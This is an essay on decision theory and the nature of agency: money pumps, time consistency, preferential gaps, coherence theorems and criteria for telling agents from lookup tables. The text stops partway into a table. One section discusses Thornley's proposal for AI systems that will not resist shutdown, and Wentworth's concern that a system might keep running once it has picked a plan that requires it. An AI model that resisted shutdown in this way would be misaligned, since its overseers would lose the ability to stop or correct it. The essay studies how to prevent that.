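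Finally, dominance applies to one choice at a time. Suppose the traveller swaps a discounted ticket to Lisbon for a ticket to Barcelona, and later swaps that for a full-price ticket to Lisbon. She never chooses a dominated option, because she has a gap between the two cities each time, but the two swaps together leave her ten euros worse off.

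## Coherence over time: plans, money pumps and past choices

The traveller's two swaps cost her ten euros, and we have to consider them together to tell whether they were a mistake. Decision theorists do this with a decision tree, a diagram of everything that could happen from the first choice onwards. Each branching point is either a choice by the system or a chance event, and every path ends in an outcome.

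In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defines a plan as a specification of what to choose at each choice point one can reach while following it. A policy also gives an action for situations that the system's own choices will prevent. A plan is dominated if the system prefers the result of another plan that was available from the start. Swapping twice is dominated, since the traveller could have refused both swaps and kept her discount. A system has diachronic coherence if its preferences, plans and choices at different times agree.

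### A fixed rule that breaks its own plans

A program might value money at its full amount if it arrives today and at half that amount if it arrives on any later day. Suppose it can choose between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31. On day 0 these are worth 50 and 55 to it, so it plans to wait for the $110. On day 30, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is still worth 55, so it takes the $100.

The program's rule has not changed, but whether its ranking was stable depends on how we describe the outcomes. The program ranks payments after a delay, such as "$100 now" and "$110 tomorrow", the same way every day. But if we describe the outcomes as payments on particular dates, its ranking reversed between day 0 and day 30. So a system can fail to carry out its plans even if it always applies the same rule.

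The program can also lose money. Suppose it is due to receive $100 on day 30. On day 0 it will pay $1 to exchange this for $110 on day 31, because the exchange is worth 5 to it. On day 30 it will pay another $1 to reverse the exchange. This leaves it $2 poorer, even though its ranking was complete and transitive at every moment.

The program's rule is a crude version of hyperbolic discounting, for which the usual formula is

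V = A/(1 + kD),

where A is the amount, D is the delay in days and k measures impatience. If k is 1, the payments are worth about 3.23 and 3.44 on day 0, and 100 and 55 on day 30. The ranking reverses nine days before the first payment. By contrast, an exponential discounter multiplies the value by the same factor for each day of delay. If the factor is 0.95, she always compares $100 with 0.95 × $110, or $104.50, so she waits for the $110 however close the payments are.

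### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties that people easily confuse:

- Stationarity concerns a single day. The ranking of two payments depends only on their amounts and on the time between them. Someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days also prefers $110 tomorrow to $100 today.
- Time invariance concerns different days and fixed delays. Someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days on day 0 has the same preference about those delays on day 30.
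- Time consistency concerns different days and fixed dates. Someone who prefers $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30 on day 0 still prefers it when day 30 arrives.

Halevy proved that any two of these properties imply the third. For example, suppose that someone's preferences are stationary and time invariant, and that on day 0 she prefers $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30. Time invariance implies that on day 30 she prefers $110 on day 61 to $100 on day 60. Stationarity then implies that on day 30 she prefers $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30, so she carries out her plan.

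A system can be stationary, time invariant or time consistent without having the other two properties. The program that halves delayed payments is only time invariant. Someone who needs cash for a festival on day 30 may prefer $100 that day to $110 the day after, whenever she is asked, but otherwise wait a day for the larger sum. Her preferences are time consistent, but neither stationary nor time invariant. Someone who discounts by 5% a day in January and by 15% a day in February has stationary preferences in each month, but in February she may abandon plans she made in January.

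The festival-goer shows that an agent can be coherent without having stationary preferences. *Time consistency and stationarity* makes the same point with a drinker whose preferences are not stationary but who agrees with her future self about whether to have wine on day 10.

Economists have often blamed broken plans on present bias, a special weight on immediate rewards. Halevy tested this on students at the University of British Columbia, 117 of them in the main experiment. They chose between $100 (or $10) immediately and a slightly different amount a week later, and also between the same payments delayed by four weeks. Four weeks later they made the second choice again, when the earlier payment had become immediate. The smallest delayed amounts that a student accepted in the three cases show which of the properties her preferences have. More than half of the students were time consistent,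 but only three-quarters of those had stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent students did have stationary preferences, so present bias cannot explain their reversals. By Halevy's theorem, their preferences must have varied with the date, as they might if a student unexpectedly ran short of cash.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A system that expects to change its mind can respond in different ways. Suppose the program can also pay $1 on day 0 to lock in the $110, which leaves it no choice on day 30.

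A naive chooser picks the plan whose result it likes best, without checking whether it will follow that plan. The naive program plans to wait, so it does not pay for the lock. On day 30 it takes the $100, a result worth 50 to it on day 0.

A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will do later and takes this into account now. It reasons by backward induction, working out its last choice first and then each earlier one. The sophisticated program predicts that without the lock it will take the $100. It compares 50 without the lock to 55 − 1 = 54 with it, and pays for the lock.

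A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out even if it would otherwise choose differently when the time comes. The resolute program waits for the $110 without paying for the lock, an outcome worth 55 to it on day 0. But on day 30 it has to pass up a payment worth 100 to it for one worth 55.

Myopic choosers treat each choice as if it were the only one they will make, so the simplest money pump works on them.

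### The money pump for cyclic preferences

The person described earlier prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. Suppose she will always pay $1 to swap her drink for one she prefers. She starts with a cup of tea. A trader offers her cocoa for the tea and $1, then coffee for the cocoa and $1, then tea for the coffee and $1. She accepts all three offers and ends up with tea again and $3 less.

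This shows a fault in her preferences only if they stay the same throughout, because each trade depends on a different one of the three preferences. Suppose instead she has an ordinary ranking every day, with cocoa at the top on Monday, coffee on Tuesday and tea on Wednesday. If the trader makes one offer a day, she loses the same $3 without having cyclic preferences. If she has a cycle on Monday but loses her taste for coffee by Tuesday, the pump stops after one trade. Gustafsson therefore holds preferences fixed in all his examples.

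Foresight also defeats the simple pump. If the drinker knows which offers are coming, she can work backwards. She would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with tea and $3 less. She prefers to keep the cocoa, having paid only $1, so she will refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer therefore gets her cocoa for $1, which she prefers to her tea, so she makes that trade and no others.

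A more elaborate pump repeats any offer that she turns down, up to three offers in all, and works even on someone who uses backward induction. But the reasoning assumes that she would go on choosing rationally, and trust herself to do so, even at points she could reach only by an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, call this assumption implausible and present a pump that avoids it. The drinker again starts with tea, and the series ends as soon as she accepts an offer:

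1. Pay $1 and keep the tea.
2. Swap the tea for coffee.
3. Swap the tea for cocoa.

She would accept the third offer, because she prefers cocoa to tea. The second offer is therefore effectively a choice between coffee and cocoa, and she would take the coffee. That makes the first a choice between coffee and tea for $1, so she pays the $1, although she could have kept the tea for nothing by refusing all three offers. The choice she reasons her way to ends the series, so her reasoning never leads her to a point that she could reach only by mistake. Gustafsson extends the series so that she pays over a million dollars, provided her preferences stay the same after a small uniform change in her wealth.

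A resolute drinker could decide to refuse every offer and then do so. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of this response and rejects them all. If the drinker keeps the tea while preferring the cocoa, she acts against a preference that already reflects everything she cares about. If her plan stops her preferring the cocoa, she escapes by giving up her cyclic preferences, as defenders of the argument think she should. If her plan makes her unable to accept, she has an option to bind herself that was not in the original decision tree. And if she starts to care about sticking to plans for its own sake, he asks why a past decision should matter to her once the reasons for it have lapsed.

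Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force someone into an irrational choice in some possible situation, however unlikely. He does not predict that people with cyclic preferences will lose money. Predicting what real systems will do requires a different assumption, about which offers they will receive and whether anything will correct their losses.

### Hammond's route to independence

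The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that good behaviour in decision trees requires both an ordinary ranking and the independence axiom. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, gives a plain summary of the premises, which Hammond has praised. Hammond considers a rule that identifies the acceptable options at every choice point, and he makes three assumptions about it:

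- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same results possible, the rule leads to the same results in both.
- Consistency: at any choice point, the rule treats what remains of the tree as a problem in its own right, however the system got there.
- Unrestricted domain: the rule applies to every finite tree that one can build from the outcomes.

The Allais choices show how these assumptions lead to independence. In both of Allais's problems, 66 of the 100 tickets pay the same under the safe and the risky option. They pay $2,400 in one problem and nothing in the other. Suppose the organiser first announces whether the winning ticket is one of the 66. If it is not, a person must still choose between $2,400 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $2,500. By consistency, she must make this choice the same way whatever the 66 tickets would have paid. By consequentialism, choosing before the announcement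 must lead to the same gamble as choosing after it. So she has to play safe in both problems or take the risk in both.

Someone who makes the Allais choices can escape the argument by rejecting one of its premises. If she is resolute, she sticks to her plan after the announcement, so her choice still depends on what the 66 tickets would have paid, which violates consistency. If she is sophisticated, the gamble she ends up with may depend on whether she chooses before or after the announcement, which violates consequentialism. This supports the view in *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* that rejecting independence does not by itself make someone inconsistent. But the sophisticated chooser may lose money. Suppose she holds the risky gamble in the problem where the 66 tickets pay nothing, and a trader will offer to swap it for the certain $2,400 if none of the 66 wins. She now prefers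 the risky gamble, but she predicts that she will accept the swap. She will therefore pay $1 to prevent the offer, although she could have kept the gamble for free by refusing it.

Hammond later recast his argument in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), which assumes that a rational person avoids results she could have recognised in advance as mistakes. He borrows an example from Leonard Savage, who had made the Allais choices and then decided he had been wrong. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 agrees to pay $2,228.41 for one with a radio, because the difference seems trivial. Then he realises he would never spend $93.85 on a radio if he already owned the car.

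The assumption of an unrestricted domain, that any outcome can appear anywhere in any tree, limits how finely a theorist can describe outcomes. Consequentialism is easy to satisfy if outcomes can include anything that matters to the person, such as the fact that she turned down tea earlier. But "cocoa after turning down tea" cannot occur in a tree where nobody offers tea, so a theorist who includes this history in the outcomes has to give up the assumption.

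Completeness comes partly from the way Hammond defines preference. He counts any acceptable option in a pair as at least as preferred as the other, so, as a comment under Grilo's post points out, a gap can look like indifference. His premises do exclude the traveller, however, because a discount does not settle her choice between the cities. As before, L+ is Lisbon with the discount, L is Lisbon without it and B is Barcelona. Between a Lisbon ticket and Barcelona, she accepts either, but she never accepts L when she could have L+. Consider three trees with the same possible results:

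1. She can take B, or go on to choose between L+ and L. She would accept only L+ at the later point, so L is not an acceptable result.
2. She can take L+, or go on to choose between L and B. By consistency, she would accept either L or B at the later point. Since L is not an acceptable result, she must not go on, so B is not acceptable either and only L+ is left.
3. She can take L, or go on to choose between L+ and B. She must be allowed to go on, since she can get L+ in no other way. By consistency, B is then acceptable too, which contradicts what we found in the second tree.

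In the second tree, the traveller could avoid trouble by going on and then refusing L because she had already passed up L+. This would violate consistency, which requires her to choose between L and B as if she had never seen the discount.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", according to which a system that cannot be described as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow dominated plans. They inferred that advanced AI systems, which would avoid such plans, would maximize expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that no such theorem exists. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are not about dominated plans. Dutch book arguments concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict only a system's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem concerns dominated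 policies for choosing actions in response to observations, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. That leaves money-pump arguments, which depend on assumptions about how a system chooses.

The traveller's two swaps are the standard money pump against preferential gaps. Her preferences allow the loss but don't force it, whereas the drinker's preferences force her to pay. Thornley points out that the traveller can avoid the loss by never choosing an option if she has already turned down one she prefers to it. After swapping her discounted Lisbon ticket for the Barcelona ticket, she would then refuse to swap Barcelona for full-price Lisbon. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, because she has no preference between those two tickets.

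Thornley shows that the rule never requires a system to act against its preferences, assuming that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades it will meet, and that it can use backward induction. Suppose the system turns down A and goes on to a choice between B and C. Since it looked ahead, it would have gone on only if at least one of them was not worse than A. The rule could conflict with its preferences only if it forbade the better one, say B, because A ≻ B, and left only C, with B ≻ C. But then A ≻ C by transitivity, so both B and C are worse than A and the system would not have gone on.

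In a different money pump, the traveller misses a gain. Suppose she starts with a full-price ticket to Lisbon and can swap it for one to Barcelona, then swap that for a discounted ticket to Lisbon. If she trades only for tickets she strictly prefers, she refuses the first swap and never gets the discount. Thornley's broader rule excludes every plan with a worse result than another available plan, and lets her choose arbitrarily among the rest. She may stop at Barcelona or go on to discounted Lisbon, but she will not keep the full-price Lisbon ticket.

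Sami Petersen has stated a similar rule formally. At each point, a plan is permissible if no plan still available is better and no plan that was acceptable earlier was better at that earlier point. The first condition also excludes a plan that is exactly as good as an inferior one. Petersen proves that a system following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could have foreseen, even when chance events affect the results. The proofs for cases involving chance assume that the system's preferences between plans stay the same from one point to the next, so they depend on stability just as the money pumps do.

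Gustafsson agrees that the traveller's two swaps are a poor way to exploit her, since she may simply keep Barcelona. His own pump for gaps is more demanding. She holds a ticket to Lisbon, and her gap between the cities survives differences of a few euros. Accepting any of these offers ends the series:

1. Pay €1 and keep Lisbon.
2. Pay €2 and keep Lisbon.
3. Swap Lisbon for Barcelona.
4. Swap Lisbon for Barcelona and pay €1.

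She might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third therefore risks paying €1 for Barcelona, with no chance of an outcome she prefers to Barcelona for free, so if she is cautious she accepts it. At the second offer, she is then choosing between Lisbon for €2 and Barcelona for free, and again she might choose either. Refusing the first therefore risks paying €2 for Lisbon, with no chance of an outcome she prefers to Lisbon for €1, so she accepts it and pays €1 for a ticket she already had.

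Thornley's rule also stops this pump, because it removes the risk of refusing the first offer. Once she has refused to pay €1 for Lisbon, she will not pay €2 for it, and once she has refused Barcelona for free, she will not pay €1 for it.

Gustafsson therefore has to argue that she cannot rationally follow the rule. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the part of the tree that she can still reach. At the fourth offer, free Barcelona is no longer available, so having refused it is a sunk cost. He thinks it would be odd to call either choice irrational when she prefers neither option to the other. He also argues that a sequence of choices can be irrational only if one of the choices, or the beliefs or preferences behind them, is irrational. On these assumptions, the irrationality comes from the gap in her preferences.

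Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that it matters little to an AI designer whether the rule is irrational. He wants to train systems to lack preferences between running for a shorter and a longer time, so that they will not resist being shut down. His proposal requires only that a system can make a plan and stick to it. That is surely possible, so Gustafsson's pump does not show that every capable system will have complete preferences. It is not yet known whether training would produce the rule or whether the preference gaps would last.

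### Will systems complete their preferences?

Wentworth argues that gaps in preferences will often not last. His example is two people who share a pizza and agree to a swap only if neither objects. Together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they cannot agree on how either compares with anchovy. If they start with mushroom, they will refuse anchovy, even if they could later have traded the anchovy for pepperoni. They would do better to commit in advance to accepting certain trades, perhaps at random, because this makes pepperoni more likely and mushroom less likely. Once committed, the pair behaves as if it had filled the gap in its preferences.

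Thornley replies that a pair who foresaw the second trade could get the pepperoni by following his broader rule, without filling any gap. If they didn't foresee it, they would never learn what they had missed and would have no reason to change. Any pressure to change would have to come from something that accounts for trades they don't foresee, such as a designer or a training process. Wentworth accepts that change could happen this way, but he also thinks that small decision trees are misleading, because a system may look ahead and still not know which trades it will meet. Thornley answers that chance nodes can represent this ignorance, and that a system can apply his rule to its forecasts.

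Even a far-sighted designer would not always gain by filling a gap in a system's preferences. Thornley imagines a short-sighted system with a gap between A and B. In one future, choosing B leads to an offer of something slightly better than A, so choosing A is dominated. In the other future, A and B change places. If the two futures are equally likely and the system chooses A with probability p, it follows a dominated plan with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. If the first future has a probability of 0.6, committing the system to B reduces the risk to 0.4. To reduce it further, the designer has to make the system look ahead, and then it could follow Thornley's rule instead. So the strength of the pressure to fill gaps depends on which trades are likely and how far ahead the system looks.

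Wentworth's second objection applies even if the rule works. Once the traveller has passed up discounted Lisbon, she will always choose Barcelona over full-price Lisbon. To an observer who sees only these later choices, she seems to prefer Barcelona. The rule may therefore fill gaps one choice at a time instead of preserving them.

Petersen distinguishes what a system actually chooses from what it could permissibly have chosen. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may pick either arbitrarily. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it has not acquired a preference for hay. As long as the possible results stay the same, further choices never force the system to pick one result over another that it could originally have picked. When unforeseen results become available, the rule can settle some choices between options the system cannot compare. But Petersen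 proves that if the outcomes fall into separate groups, and the system can compare any two outcomes within a group but none across groups, the choice between the best outcomes of the different groups always stays open.

This limit fits the traveller less well than it fits the systems Thornley wants to build. A large enough discount would make the traveller choose Lisbon, so her tickets do not fall into separate groups. Wentworth could also accept the case of the mule and still say that safety depends on what a system does after it has picked a plan. If an AI system picks a plan on which it keeps running, it may go on to do whatever the plan requires. Thornley's proposal includes further conditions to prevent this.

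Thornley himself has pointed out a more basic weakness. The argument that agents preserve their goals does not extend to the gaps in their preferences. If a system with a gap between x and y later comes to prefer x, it will choose x, and its current preferences give it no reason to prevent the change.

### The record of past choices

Thornley's rule uses information that is not in the traveller's ranking. Suppose two travellers have the same preferences, and each holds a ticket to Barcelona that she can swap for full-price Lisbon. One won her ticket in a raffle, so she may swap it or keep it. The other gave up discounted Lisbon for hers, so she has to refuse the swap. If we knew only their rankings and present options, we would have to make the same prediction for both.

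The second traveller needs some record of the options she has turned down, but it can be short. If she has turned down two options and prefers one to the other, she can forget the worse one, because anything worse than that is also worse than the better one. She could instead remember her original plan. The philosopher Michael Bratman gives plans a much larger role in agency, but here a plan need only be a stored instruction.

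*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences seems to assume agents without memory. Strictly, his agents may remember everything, but he denies that their past choices bear on what it is rational for them to do now.

One could try to do without a separate record of past choices by putting the same information into the traveller's preferences or outcomes. If turning down the discount makes her prefer Barcelona to full-price Lisbon, she can follow her present ranking, but that ranking is not stable. If her outcomes include "full-price Lisbon after refusing the discount", she can have one stable ranking, but she still has to remember whether she refused the discount to know which outcomes are on offer. However we describe her, something about her must depend on what she did before.

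A system with complete, transitive and unchanging preferences does not need to remember its past choices. At each choice point, it can pick the best remaining result regardless of how it got there, and if no chance events are involved, it will never follow a dominated plan. If chance events are involved, its preferences must also satisfy independence, as the Allais choices show. A memory of past choices can therefore serve some of the purposes for which decision theorists usually require completeness and independence.

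### Rationality at a time

The philosopher Brian Hedden has defended time-slice rationality, the view that what someone ought to believe, prefer or do at a given time depends only on her mental states at that time. On this view, her past choices place no rational demands on her, and her beliefs about her own past and future attitudes should influence her in the same way as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

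One of Hedden's arguments concerns personal identity. If a past plan bound only the person who made it, we would have to settle whether someone is still that person before we could say what is rational for them. In a long-standing thought experiment, the halves of a woman's brain are put into two new bodies, and two people wake up with her memories and intentions. Philosophers disagree about whether either of them is her. Hedden finds it implausible that this dispute should decide whether they have a reason to carry out her plan. Another argument starts from the idea that rationality depends on what a person can access from her present point of view, and a choice she has entirely forgotten cannot guide her.

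On this view, a money pump resembles a group of people who each choose sensibly but do badly together. If every fisherman on a lake takes a few extra fish, the stock may collapse, although none of them could have saved it alone. Likewise, the traveller on Tuesday cannot undo what she did on Monday, and on Monday she could not simply make Tuesday's choice in advance. Her loss is unfortunate but doesn't show that she was irrational on either day.

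Hedden's view and Gustafsson's argument for completeness share the premise that a series of choices cannot be irrational unless something is wrong at one of the moments in it. Gustafsson adds that knowingly paying for what one could have kept for free is irrational, and concludes that the fault lies in the traveller's preferences. A time-slice theorist can deny that the series is irrational, and so need not fault the gap in the traveller's preferences. Someone who accepts the gap but considers the loss irrational has to hold that rationality can make demands on the whole series, or at least that a past refusal can make a present choice irrational.

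The most natural objection to the time-slice view is that people can do badly over time without making a mistake at any moment. Suppose the traveller sets off for the airport, switches to the Barcelona train halfway there, then turns back, and keeps changing course until she has missed both. Each change is permissible if she has no preference between the cities. Tenenbaum's radio listener, who never writes her book, goes wrong in much the same way. A time-slice theorist can reply that the traveller reasoned badly at the time, because she should have noticed that dithering would make her miss both trips. This reply works if she can predict that she will keep dithering. If she reasonably expects at each moment to stay on her new course, it is hard to find the moment at which she went wrong.

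Reasoning also takes time. To work backwards through a decision tree, the drinker has to reach a conclusion about the last offer and still hold it when she considers the one before. If she dropped it halfway for no reason, we would ordinarily say she had reasoned badly. A defender of time-slice rationality can reply that her mind malfunctioned without violating any requirement of rationality, but that distinction seems weak when the mechanism that malfunctioned is the one she reasons with.

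This dispute matters much less for predicting behaviour. A record of past choices is part of a system's present state, so even a system that follows Thornley's rule acts only on its present state. If Hedden is right, a system that ignored its record would not be irrational for that reason, but it would still lose ten euros on some pairs of trades that a system using its record would avoid.

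## Whether the formal conditions are enough, and whether agents need them

Suppose a system meets all the conditions discussed above. It ranks a restricted set of outcomes, such as holidays or sums of money, and its ranking stays the same throughout the period of observation. It never picks a stochastically dominated gamble or follows a dominated plan. The sufficiency thesis is that any such system is an agent, and the necessity thesis is that every agent meets these conditions. Either thesis could be true without the other.

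### The lookup-table objection

The main objection to the sufficiency thesis is a short argument:

1. A lookup table could meet all the conditions.
2. A lookup table is not an agent.
3. So a system can meet all the conditions without being an agent.

The first premise is plausible because a machine could copy the choices of someone who meets the conditions. Suppose a traveller who meets them makes twenty choices in a row, each from one of ten possible menus. There are about 1.1 × 10²⁰ possible sequences of one to twenty menus, and a list could record what she would choose at the end of each. A machine that keeps track of the menus so far and looks up its answer in this list would choose exactly as she would. If the conditions concern only what a system would choose, the machine meets them too. It also obeys Thornley's rule about options one has turned down, provided that she does, because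 each entry depends on everything that came before.

One could deny the first premise by treating preferences as mental states that cause choices, as Dietrich and List do. The machine would then have no preferences, because nothing in it ranks Lisbon above Barcelona. But this reply adds a condition, that the right kind of mental states produce the choices, and we would need to know when a machine has such states.

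The second premise rests largely on intuition. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) defends a similar claim about intelligence. He considers the view that a system is intelligent if it is disposed to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He imagines programmers who write out every one-hour conversation in which one party sounds like an ordinary person. Their machine finds a conversation that begins with what the two sides have typed so far and types the next line. It replies sensibly to everything, but Block concludes that it has no intelligence, because it only retrieves what the programmers wrote. He would count Martians as intelligent if they behaved like us but had very different psychological mechanisms, so he does not require intelligent beings to think as humans do.

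Block's machine doesn't meet the formal conditions as it stands. Its list includes conversations from people who love tea and from people who hate it, so it might praise tea today and complain about it tomorrow. For it to meet them, the programmers would have to keep only the conversations that one consistent person would have.

Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows this. If he is right, a better description of behaviour might exclude the table without anyone looking inside it. But it is hard to see how this would help with the traveller's table, which makes every choice she would make.

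Nobody could build Block's machine. With an alphabet of 27 characters, there are about 10¹⁴³¹ possible texts of a thousand characters, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that chooses coherently in a very wide range of situations must therefore be doing something other than looking up answers. So meeting the formal conditions can be good evidence of agency, though this doesn't refute the objection that meeting them is not enough to make a system an agent.

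The table may fall short because its entries are not connected. Altering one entry changes only one choice, whereas if the traveller stops caring about architecture, she will choose differently from hundreds of menus at once, because that concern affects all those choices. Shea's account of agency excludes stored tables for a similar reason.

### A thermostat and a market

A thermostat turns a heater on when the room is below 20 degrees and off when it is above. One can describe it as preferring temperatures closer to 20. This preference never changes, and no trader can exploit it. But the thermostat meets the conditions mainly because nobody can offer it a gamble or a sequence of trades, so it has few opportunities to violate them.

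*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) reports the common intuition that a thermostat is not a true agent, although some writers call it one. Someone who thinks the formal conditions are enough could exclude the thermostat by also requiring that a system face a wide range of choices, but this would not exclude the traveller's lookup table.

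In a market for bread, the price rises when buyers want more than the bakers offer and falls when they want less. An observer could say that the market prefers a smaller gap between supply and demand, although nobody in it needs to have this aim. The trades also reveal a ranking. People trade only if both sides agree, so the market moves from one distribution of goods to another only if no trader objects. This ranking has many gaps, like that of the couple who share a pizza, and the market can miss gains as they did. Still, the ranking is quite stable, and the market resists many simple money pumps. Most people would say that the buyers and the bakers are agents and that the market is not.

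### Agents as systems that we can interpret

Interpretationists accept the table as an agent, because they judge agency by a test like Dennett's. We can predict a system from its physics, from its design, or from the beliefs and desires we attribute to it, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. To predict the traveller's table from its physics, we would have to inspect up to 10²⁰ entries. Someone who knows her tastes could predict it in a moment, so the table easily passes Dennett's test.

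In the 1970s the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis proposed further rules for interpreters. Davidson argued that an interpreter has to find a speaker mostly consistent and mostly right about the world, because otherwise the interpreter would have no basis for attributing any particular belief to her. Lewis added that an interpreter should attribute the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable given the person's life history. He also defined mental states by their causal roles, so he could reject the table more easily than Dennett can.

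McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) make this approach mathematical in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They pair a system with an imaginary environment in which "success" may occur at any step, whether or not the system observes it. If the system's policy maximises its chance of at least one success, an observer may say that it believes it is in that environment and wants to succeed. They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For any deterministic policy, an observer can suppose that the system believes it will have no chance of success unless it does exactly what it does. This interpretation resembles the utility function that fits every policy.

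Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look inside the system too. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which one acts for rewards without seeing the true state of the world. They define an agent as a machine together with a POMDP that one can interpret it as solving. The interpretation assigns a belief to each internal state of the machine and has to meet two requirements:

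- When an input moves the machine from one internal state to another, the new belief must be the one that Bayes' rule yields from the old belief and the input.
- In every internal state, the machine must take the action that is optimal for the belief assigned to that state.

These requirements do exclude some interpretations. For example, a roof flap might open when its sensor is wet and shut when it is dry. We can interpret it as wanting to collect rainwater and believing that a wet sensor means rain. If the flap got stuck in one internal state, its belief would never change, so we could no longer say that it was uncertain about the weather and learned about it from the sensor.

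But we could also interpret the working flap as wanting to let in sunshine and wrongly believing that a wet sensor means sun. Its beliefs then follow Bayes' rule just as well, and opening is still the best action. Biehl and Virgo do not require beliefs to be true, since a consistent reasoner can be mistaken about its surroundings. We could also suppose that the flap gets the same reward whatever it does, which makes every action optimal.

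Even an observer who knows what counts as success for a system may be unable to determine its beliefs. McGregor and colleagues give the example of a system that has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at the first step. If it succeeds, it enters room X, where action A brings another success. If it fails, it enters room Y, where action B brings its first success. It can't tell the rooms apart. Since it needs only one success, it should choose B, which raises its chance of at least one success from 0.9 to 1. An observer can explain this choice by saying that the system is certain it is in Y. But the observer can equally say that the system thinks X is nine times as likely as Y, and chooses B because it has nothing more to gain in X.

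The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is unique except for its zero and unit, whereas these interpretations can differ completely. McGregor and colleagues count this as a strength, because whether and how to take the intentional stance is a choice. But they admit that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to decide which interpretation is better, or which systems it is most fruitful to treat as agents. Interpretationists therefore have to accept the lookup table and find a way to exclude trivial interpretations.

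Interpretationists who want to predict timing and mistakes as well as choices might have a reason to look inside a lookup table. As McGregor and colleagues point out, someone can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. The two beliefs describe the same situation, and to explain why people are slow or make mistakes when they move from one to the other, we need to know how they process information. A table could produce both answers equally fast, which these interpretationists could count against it.

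### Acting differently if actions had different effects

Causal accounts add a condition that excludes the thermostat. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A profit-maximizing firm meets this condition because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the flow as well as anything could, but it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

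They illustrate the idea with a mouse that stands between two squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.3. If an experimenter changes q to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials, going left becomes the better choice, and the mouse switches. It also switches if p falls to 0.25, so that it usually slips the wrong way.

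Further experiments can show what the mouse cares about for its own sake. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means. It still responds to changes in how it gets the cheese when the cheese has no further effects, as long as its choice makes some difference, so it cares about the cheese for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into an algorithm that identifies which variables in a system are decisions and which are goals.

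A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching on the heater in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, they treat the training of a machine-learning system as an agent, but generally not the trained policy, because it no longer changes.

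The price rule of the bread market also fails the test. It normally closes the gap between supply and demand because a higher price discourages buyers. In a speculative bubble, a higher price attracts buyers, but the price still rises whenever demand exceeds supply, which widens the gap. The individual buyers and bakers can adapt to such a change, so they pass the test.

A small lookup table fails if its entries depend only on what it faces at the moment. But a table that copied everything the mouse would do over hundreds of trials would include entries for trials in which the ice reversed its steps. After enough of these, it would switch sides just as the mouse does. Whether a system acts differently when its actions have different effects is still a fact about what it would do in various circumstances, and Block designed his machine to match all such behavior. So Kenton and colleagues can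 exclude the rock and the thermostat, but to exclude the largest tables they would have to add a condition about inner processes.

Their account may also exclude too much, such as a paralysed woman who cannot switch sides, whatever she learns about the cheese. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* uses cases like this to argue that we cannot judge agency by behaviour alone, because outside obstacles may prevent a system from acting as it otherwise could. In terms of Block's distinction between dispositions and capacities, the woman has no disposition to go left, but she has the capacity, because she would go left if her muscles worked. To attribute a capacity, we need to know which internal conditions are missing, so again we have to look inside the system.

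Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm correctly identifies agents under certain assumptions. One is that every agent maximizes expected utility in every situation an experimenter could set up, and another is that agents never switch between equally good options for no reason. The traveller with a gap between Lisbon and Barcelona violates both, since she might choose one city in one experiment and the other in the next. She still satisfies the informal definition, because she would change her plans if the trains went somewhere else. The theorem assumes more coherence than the definition requires, so it cannot show that agents must be coherent.

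### Boundaries and norms of a system's own

If a human and her robot assistant have the same goal, the causal algorithm wrongly classifies them as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues hope to correct this in future work. Organizational accounts start from the question of what makes something a single agent.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three requirements. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, must be the active source of what it does, and must regulate its activity by norms of its own. They illustrate the requirements with simple cases:

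| Case | Distinguishes itself? | Active source? | Norm of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
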